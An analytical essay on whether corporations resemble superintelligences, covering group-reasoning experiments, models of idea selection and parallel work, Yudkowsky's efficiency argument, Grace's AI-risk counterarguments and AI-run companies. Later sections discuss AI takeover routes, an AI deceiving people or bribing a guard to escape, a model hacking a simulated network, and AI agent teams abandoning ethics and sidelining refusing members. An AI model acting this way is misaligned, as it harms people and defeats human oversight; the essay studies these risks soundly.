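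In 2006 the psychologist Patrick Laughlin and colleagues asked people, either alone or in groups of three, four or five, to work out which digit each of ten letters stood for. On each trial, the solvers proposed a sum written in letters, learned the answer in letters and tested a guess about the code. Groups needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of people working alone. So groups can beat their best member on a problem that requires joint reasoning. But groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. The puzzle also suited groups, because once someone explains a correct deduction, the others can see that it is right.

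Other results are less direct. AI Impacts reports that Taylor and Faust (1952) found groups of four no better than pairs at a game of twenty questions. The best of four people is on average better than the best of two, so either that difference was too small to detect or the larger groups didn't use all of their talent. Thorndike (1938) found that groups beat individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them.

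Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave groups tasks including visual puzzles, brainstorming, negotiation and playing draughts against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and their performance depended more on how well the members coordinated than on their average or highest intelligence. The study examined why some groups do better than others. People sometimes cite it as proof that groups are smarter than their members, but a group with a brilliant member might outperform other groups and still do worse than that member would alone.

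Companies may do better than these experiments suggest, because their teams usually have a history of working together. McHaney and colleagues (2015) found that groups with such a history detected lies better than newly formed groups. But the experiments used groups of two to five people, so they don't show how a group of ten thousand would perform.

### Keeping the best of many ideas

Robert Miles simulated what happens as a team grows. Everyone on the team suggests an idea, and the team keeps the best one. The quality of each idea follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If the ideas are independent, the expected quality of the best of $n$ ideas is

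$$100 + 20\,m_n,$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 0.56 for two people, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The best idea is therefore worth about 111, 131, 150 and 165, respectively. The figures Miles gives aloud are lower, about 125 for 100 people and 135 for 1,000, and they fit a standard deviation nearer 10.

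A formula from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, allows us to extend the calculation to much larger teams:

$$m_n \approx (0.2069 \ln \ln n + 0.942)^4.$$

For 100 million people this gives about 5.7, so their best idea would be worth about 214. This team is 100,000 times larger than the team of 1,000, but its best idea is only 30% better.

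Still, one person working alone would reach 165 only about once in 1,700 attempts. Miles accepts that a team performing at this level would be superintelligent in a sense, but each of its ideas would come from a single human mind.

The model also assumes everyone is equally able. AISafety.info argues that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, as Einstein did. If the theory required an idea worth 200, ten thousand people with a mean of 100 would together have about a 0.3% chance of producing one, while one person with a mean of 180 would have a 16% chance at each attempt. A company facing such a problem should look for that person instead of hiring another ten thousand average people.

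Miles adds that real companies would do worse than his model, because people's ideas are correlated and because someone has to recognise the best one. Colleagues often have the same training and read the same reports, so they tend to miss the same things. If the correlation between any two people's ideas is $\rho$, the expected best falls to

$$100 + 20\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_n.$$

Misjudging ideas can also lower the result. Suppose the ideas are independent, but a manager misjudges each one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 20 and picks the one that looks best. This lowers the expected result exactly as much as a correlation of 0.5 between ideas does. The table shows the expected quality of the idea the team adopts.

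| People | Independent ideas, perfect manager | Correlation of 0.5 *or* fallible manager | Correlation of 0.5 *and* fallible manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 | 108 | 105 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 | 113 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 | 126 |

With both problems, a thousand people do worse than ten people who think independently and have a perfect manager.

Assuming that misjudgments are random may be too optimistic, because the best ideas can be the hardest to recognise. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program's 37th move in one game looked like a mistake to expert commentators but proved decisive. Miles argues that a company playing Go would never have made this move, because even if an employee had suggested it, the strongest players would have rejected it.

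This limit matters less where a company can test ideas cheaply. A programmer can run two versions of a program and see which is faster without understanding why. Test-launching rockets costs far more, and telling from the blueprints whether a rocket will explode takes much the same skill as designing one that won't.

### Why more people do not think faster

Companies can finish a large project much sooner than one person could, but Miles distinguishes throughput, the amount of work done in a given time, from latency, the time a single piece of work takes from start to finish. If a clerk needs a day to process an insurance claim, a thousand clerks can process a thousand claims a day, though each customer still waits a day.

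Adding people shortens a project only to the extent that the work splits up. Let $f$ be the fraction of the work that people must do in sequence. With $n$ equally fast workers and no time lost to coordination, the project goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{f + (1-f)/n},$$

which can never exceed $1/f$. Suppose that a project would take one person 100 weeks and that 10 of those weeks consist of steps that each depend on the one before. Ninety people could finish in 11 weeks, but even a million would need more than 10. Real companies also lose time to meetings and approvals, so they often react more slowly than one competent person would.

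The chess games illustrate Yudkowsky's point that speed "does not parallelize". The crowds depended on having at least a day for each move. Sandler reports that a faster pace, which one opponent insisted on, undermined the team's main strength, its ability to organise itself. At one second per move, a crowd would not have time to vote.

### Could better organisation lift the limits?

A commenter on AISafety.info's article distinguished people who merely work side by side from people whose work is organised. The commenter saw no reason why a sufficiently clever organisation of ordinary minds could not think more deeply, or even faster, than any of its members.

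The reader is right about depth, at least in principle. A million people with pencils could carry out the calculations of a modern Go program by hand, and they would then play better than any human, even if none of them knew the rules. But suppose the program needs a trillion multiplications for each move, and each person can do one every ten seconds. Even if the work split up perfectly and nobody slept, each move would take almost four months. The skill would also come from the program rather than from the people's understanding of Go.

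The case for speed is weaker. A company can prepare for events it foresees, as an airline does when it writes emergency procedures, and then respond to them quickly. But when something unexpected happens, somebody has to think about it, and changing how the company is organised doesn't make that person think faster.

Companies can, however, build machines. AlphaGo came from DeepMind, a company that Google owned. DeepMind's staff turned the problem of playing Go into the problem of writing and training a program, which a team can divide up much as Boeing divides up the design of an airliner. They did not need to become better at Go than the world champion themselves. Miles avoids this complication by assuming that corporations do not use AI, and it does not arise in Yudkowsky's example, which is set in 2010. The premise is much more plausible as a claim about what people can do together with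 their own minds than as a claim about what a company can do with the machines it builds.

Whether a company can outdo its best strategist then depends largely on whether corporate strategy resembles Go, as Yudkowsky believes. In one respect it is more like aircraft design, because staff can study costs, customers and rivals separately. But a company usually can't try two grand strategies in the same market and keep the better one. A few people at the top have to choose, so the company can benefit only from ideas whose merit they recognise. That makes Yudkowsky's view plausible, but neither the chess games nor the laboratory experiments compared a large company's strategy with what its best strategist would have chosen alone.

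## Arguments over what this shows about AI risk

Even if Yudkowsky is right about companies' mistakes and the limits of groups, showing that companies are not superintelligences takes further argument, and showing that AI is the greater danger takes still more.

### Must a superintelligence be efficient?

Yudkowsky's efficiency argument works only if every superintelligence is efficient. It is not enough for every efficient agent to be superintelligent. A reader's short proof on Arbital that every superintelligence is efficient assumes that an AI never keeps a bias it knows about, and that a superintelligence is by definition better than humans at predicting its own remaining errors.

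The first assumption is fairly safe for beliefs, since someone who knows her watch is five minutes slow adds five minutes. But an AI might leave a small error alone if correcting it took more effort than it was worth. It might also announce a false estimate to deceive people, and anyone who knew its motive could then predict the direction of the error.

The second assumption has a bigger hole, because the better forecaster may still lack something that the worse one knows. Suppose that a quantity is $X = A + B$, where $A$ and $B$ are independent and average zero, with standard deviations of 10 and 2. An AI can observe only $A$, and a human only $B$. The AI's best estimate is $\hat{X} = A$, so its error is

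$$\hat{X} - X = -B.$$

The AI's typical error is 2, while the human's would be 10. But the human knows $B$, and so knows exactly how far off the AI is. The AI is therefore not epistemically efficient relative to the human, even though it is five times as accurate. Similarly, a shopkeeper who has just heard that the council will close his street tomorrow could correct an expert forecaster's prediction of his sales.

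Yudkowsky's reasoning about the star avoids this problem because nobody has private information about the number of hydrogen atoms in it. His argument shows that a superintelligence could use any line of thought open to a human, but not that it would know every fact a human knows. The proof works for a system that has access to humanity's information and beats every human at every task, including finding its own faults.

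A system can be formidable even if humans can sometimes improve on its decisions. A grandmaster who could improve on one move by the chess programs of Yudkowsky's day would still have lost to them, because he would have made worse mistakes on other moves.

### Whether efficiency matters for risk

A commenter on Arbital more or less agreed that a corporation is not a superintelligence by Nick Bostrom's definition, but thought this had little bearing on how people use the comparison. The commenter argued that efficiency roughly means being smarter than humans in every way, whereas most arguments about AI concern systems that are smarter in *some* ways. In the commenter's view, neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI changes abruptly when humans lose their last advantage. The only such change the commenter could name was in how hard it becomes for humans to do anything useful.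 The commenter therefore considered efficiency "a sufficient condition for lots of interesting phenomena" but necessary for almost nothing.

The commenter also thought that Yudkowsky was wasting a chance to explain AI alignment, because people think about AI better when they picture an idealised corporation than an idealised human, though neither picture is very good. A likely reason is that people credit an imagined human with pity and common sense, which they don't expect from a company. The commenter added that many solutions to aligning AI with human values would also work for organisations, and that a really good proposal for organisations would be worth considering for AI.

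An unsigned reply, probably by Yudkowsky, defends the concept of efficiency. It argues that enough cognitive power should produce efficiency, and that market prices and game-playing programs are familiar precedents. It adds that the concept provides a short answer to anyone who predicts that a powerful AI will overlook a strategy a human can see, and helps separate important superintelligences from "much weaker objects like corporations". But the reply concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires.

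This is a good defence of efficiency as a tool for reasoning. If someone says that a superintelligence would stay locked up because it wouldn't think of bribing a guard, the concept explains what is wrong with the prediction. But the reply doesn't answer the commenter's main point, that an AI could be dangerous without being efficient. It also says that an AI that isn't efficient at chess can't play superhuman chess, which contradicts Arbital's account of the chess programs of the time.

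Visible errors can help people control a system, but people may see an error without being able to stop it. Investors can watch a company waste money for years, and a defender who spots a flaw in an AI's plan may have no time to exploit it.

### The argument for AI risk, applied to corporations

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, used corporations to test the argument for AI risk itself. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster. She summarised the argument roughly as follows:

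1. Superhuman AI systems will probably be directed at goals.
2. If so, the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
3. If most of these systems have bad goals, they will probably take control of the future, either rapidly or by gradually accumulating power.

Grace then replaced "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals society wants. They also have far more power than the average person. By the same reasoning, they should be about to end humanity's control of its future. Grace accepted that the argument points to real problems with corporations, but few people consider those problems an existential threat.

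Someone might answer that corporations consist of humans who can restrain them, or that corporations are not smart or coherent enough to take over. Grace responds that the argument for AI risk should then include these differences as premises, so that people can check whether they hold for AI.

Yudkowsky's work on corporations helps supply one such premise. The gradual form of Grace's third step relies on the system having "far greater intelligence" than humans, and the evidence on companies' mistakes and on groups suggests that corporations don't have it. The repaired argument would include the claim that AI systems will far exceed humans even on tasks that people can't split up. Because that claim is about AI, no amount of evidence about companies' mistakes can establish it.

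Grace also doubts that AI should be measured against the best individual human. She attributes most human power to shared knowledge and coordination. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat smarter than von Neumann might therefore achieve less than a large company on many projects. Its human rivals would also have AI tools.

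The usual answer to Grace is that AI can grow in ways that corporations can't. A company with two million employees employs about one in 4,000 people in the world, and it can grow only by recruiting from the rest. Its staff also have interests of their own, so coordinating them becomes difficult. Suppose a developer can run two million copies of an AI, each as capable as one worker, and that the number doubles every year. After twelve years there would be about eight billion copies, roughly one for every human. Even if the first superhuman AI could not overpower humanity, a later one might.

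The calculation shows how fast the supply of labour could grow, but it doesn't measure power. Copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas and the same oversights, so a million copies may be little better than a thousand at finding a brilliant plan. People would also improve their defences over the twelve years, and some of the AI systems might help restrain the others. Much would then depend on whether people can verify that those systems are on their side.

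Governments are a harder test of Grace's objection than corporations. The largest have far more people and money than any company, and some have built nuclear arsenals and come close to using them. Governments have seized enormous power and brought disaster on millions of people. They have done this despite making many visible mistakes, so an organisation evidently doesn't need to be efficient to be catastrophic. Corporations' relatively mild record may be partly due to governments not letting them keep nuclear weapons. However, no government has ruled everyone or lasted forever. Their record therefore makes Grace's comparison less reassuring, but it doesn't show that powerful organisations usually lead to existential disaster.

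### The other differences

Yudkowsky saw efficiency as one difference between a corporation and a superintelligence, and Arbital's comparison of the two lists several more. The argument for AI risk rests on only some of them, and which ones depends on whether AI takes control rapidly or gradually.

| Difference from a corporation | Needed for a rapid takeover? | Needed for a gradual loss of control? |
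|---|---|---|
| The AI improves its own algorithms | Probably, unless it starts with a large advantage | No |
| It thinks much faster than people | Probably | No |
| It makes perfectly cooperative copies of itself | No, but they would help | No |
| It has no rivals of equal ability | Yes, unless the rivals join in | No |
| It doesn't depend on people who might refuse | Yes | Yes |

A company can retrain its staff but can't redesign their brains. Yudkowsky remarks that corporate attempts at self-improvement tend to produce bureaucracy instead of genetically engineered executives. An AI, however, might be able to rewrite the procedures by which it thinks. This ability matters most for a rapid takeover, which requires some source of sudden advantage. A gradual loss of control could happen without it, because human developers could make all the improvements.

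How much rivals can constrain an AI depends partly on how fast it thinks. A corporation faces other companies of its own size, governments, trading partners and the public, all made up of people who think about as fast as its own staff. Yudkowsky imagines a leading AI project whose nearest competitor is two months behind. If the leading AI thought a thousand times faster than a human, those two months would give it the equivalent of about 167 years of thought. With a smaller difference in speed or a closer competitor, the AI would have to bargain with its rivals as companies do. Bargaining among AI systems would not necessarily protect humans, who could lose influence while the systems competed.

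The last row of the table matters for both routes. Yudkowsky points out that even tobacco companies consist entirely of humans who might balk at being turned into paperclips. These people's interests also differ from the company's. If a company had a rival's chief executive assassinated, the people who organised the killing would risk prison, while much of the profit would go to others. A paperclip maximizer would have no such conflict between its plan and the interests of those carrying it out.

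This protection has limits, since tobacco companies found enough staff willing to sell a lethal product to other people. Refusal therefore works best against harms that the staff themselves would suffer or find abhorrent. The protection also doesn't depend on how intelligent a corporation is, because a company could become epistemically and instrumentally efficient and still need thousands of people to work for it.

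### Present AI systems

Recent AI systems can be much more capable in one domain than in another. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged them by the standards it applies to its staff. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

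These models are not efficient relative to Epoch's staff, because the staff could see how to do the work better. In research tasks the models tended to settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work. Yet Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 has also solved two open problems in theoretical physics. He says the business professor Ethan Mollick calls the model "jagged AGI", meaning an artificial general intelligence with very uneven abilities.

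Hacking is among the strongest of these abilities. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. A real attack might be harder, but a model can evidently be a capable hacker even if it falls short as a research assistant.

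This supports the commenter on Arbital. Someone who applied Yudkowsky's test to GPT-6.2 Astra would correctly conclude that it is not a superintelligence, but would learn very little about whether it could break into a hospital's computers. Likewise, companies' poor judgment about strategy doesn't prevent them from doing harm through what they do well.

Comparing Fable's two versions also illustrates the answer to Grace about growth. The best average score on Epoch's tasks rose from 65% to 82% between the two reports, published less than a month apart, and companies rarely improve their judgment that fast.

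### Companies that run on AI

Robert Miles compared corporations with superintelligences without considering corporations that use AI. If AI systems do most of a company's thinking, its most capable member may be an AI, and the company can make decisions without waiting for people. It may also stop depending on employees who could refuse orders.

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how teams of AI agents behave when profit and ethics conflict. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic. They built a consultancy, where agents emailed one another as managers, specialists and interns, and a software team, where project managers assigned work to coders. They compared each organisation with a single agent running on the same model.

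The consultancy had ten assignments based on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies. One was to raise a regional bank's profits, based on a case in which the lender Countrywide Financial had raised its own through discriminatory lending. The software team had to build a news recommender, using data in which false stories attracted more views, and a system for deciding, on a limited budget, which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

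On average, the organisations did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. In the main test, with Claude Opus 4.1, AI graders scored the consultancy's proposals from 1 to 7 on how well they followed Anthropic's published principles for its models. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than the organisations. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused the job more often, but 2.27 points remained when the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters who did not know which system had produced each proposal found the same pattern.

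Part of the explanation is that agents working on a narrow piece of the problem lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole. How the agents handled refusals is more relevant to Yudkowsky's point about members who balk. When some refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. A human employee whose colleagues ignore her can resign, call a regulator or talk to a journalist, and the company then has to find a replacement who won't do the same.

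Shen and colleagues designed the tasks to create conflicts between profit and ethics, and they claim only that realistic cases of this kind exist. Opus 4.1 is also well behind the best models of late 2026. So the experiment can't be used to estimate how often AI-run companies would misbehave, but it does show that an organisation can misbehave even when its members are well-behaved.

Outsiders might lose some of their influence over companies too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people now influence firms by striking, boycotting products and choosing where to work. If AI can do the work, a harmful industry can easily get competent labour, and unions lose their leverage. Consumers also lose influence as their share of the economy's resources shrinks. Human supervisors may be unable to compensate, because AI labour could become too fast and complex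 for them to follow.

Large companies already acknowledge small versions of the problem. *Unmitigated* (2026), a review of how the world's largest companies are responding to AI risks, quotes a warning from Salesforce that its AI could send emails a sales manager had not reviewed. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, says that AI is most defensible when it assists human decisions instead of replacing them. A company can easily hold that view when waiting for human approval has little downside, but may find it harder once competitors stop waiting.

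The economist Robin Hanson is less worried. His blog post *Reply to Christiano on AI Risk* considers organisations run by software, without human managers. He argues that they probably wouldn't evade contracts or regulation much more easily than today's organisations do. In his view, humans could therefore be all right as long as law and government still respected their property rights or political representation. People could own shares in such an organisation and live on the returns, even if they wouldn't trust it to run a charity.

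Legal scholars have begun to consider what form these organisations might take. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes special corporations for AI agents, called "A-corps", which would have human owners. One objection is that A-corps would hasten humanity's loss of power. The paper replies that someone must receive the profits from automating labour, and that under present arrangements they may well go to the few companies that develop and own the technology. It favours political remedies for other kinds of disempowerment.

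Both Hanson's optimism and the case for A-corps therefore depend on governments remaining able and willing to enforce people's rights over machines. Today a court can deter a company partly because its directors fear prison and its employees can testify against them. If a company ran almost entirely on AI, a court could still fine the owners or order them to shut the system down, but it would need a way to find out what the system had done and make sure it stopped.
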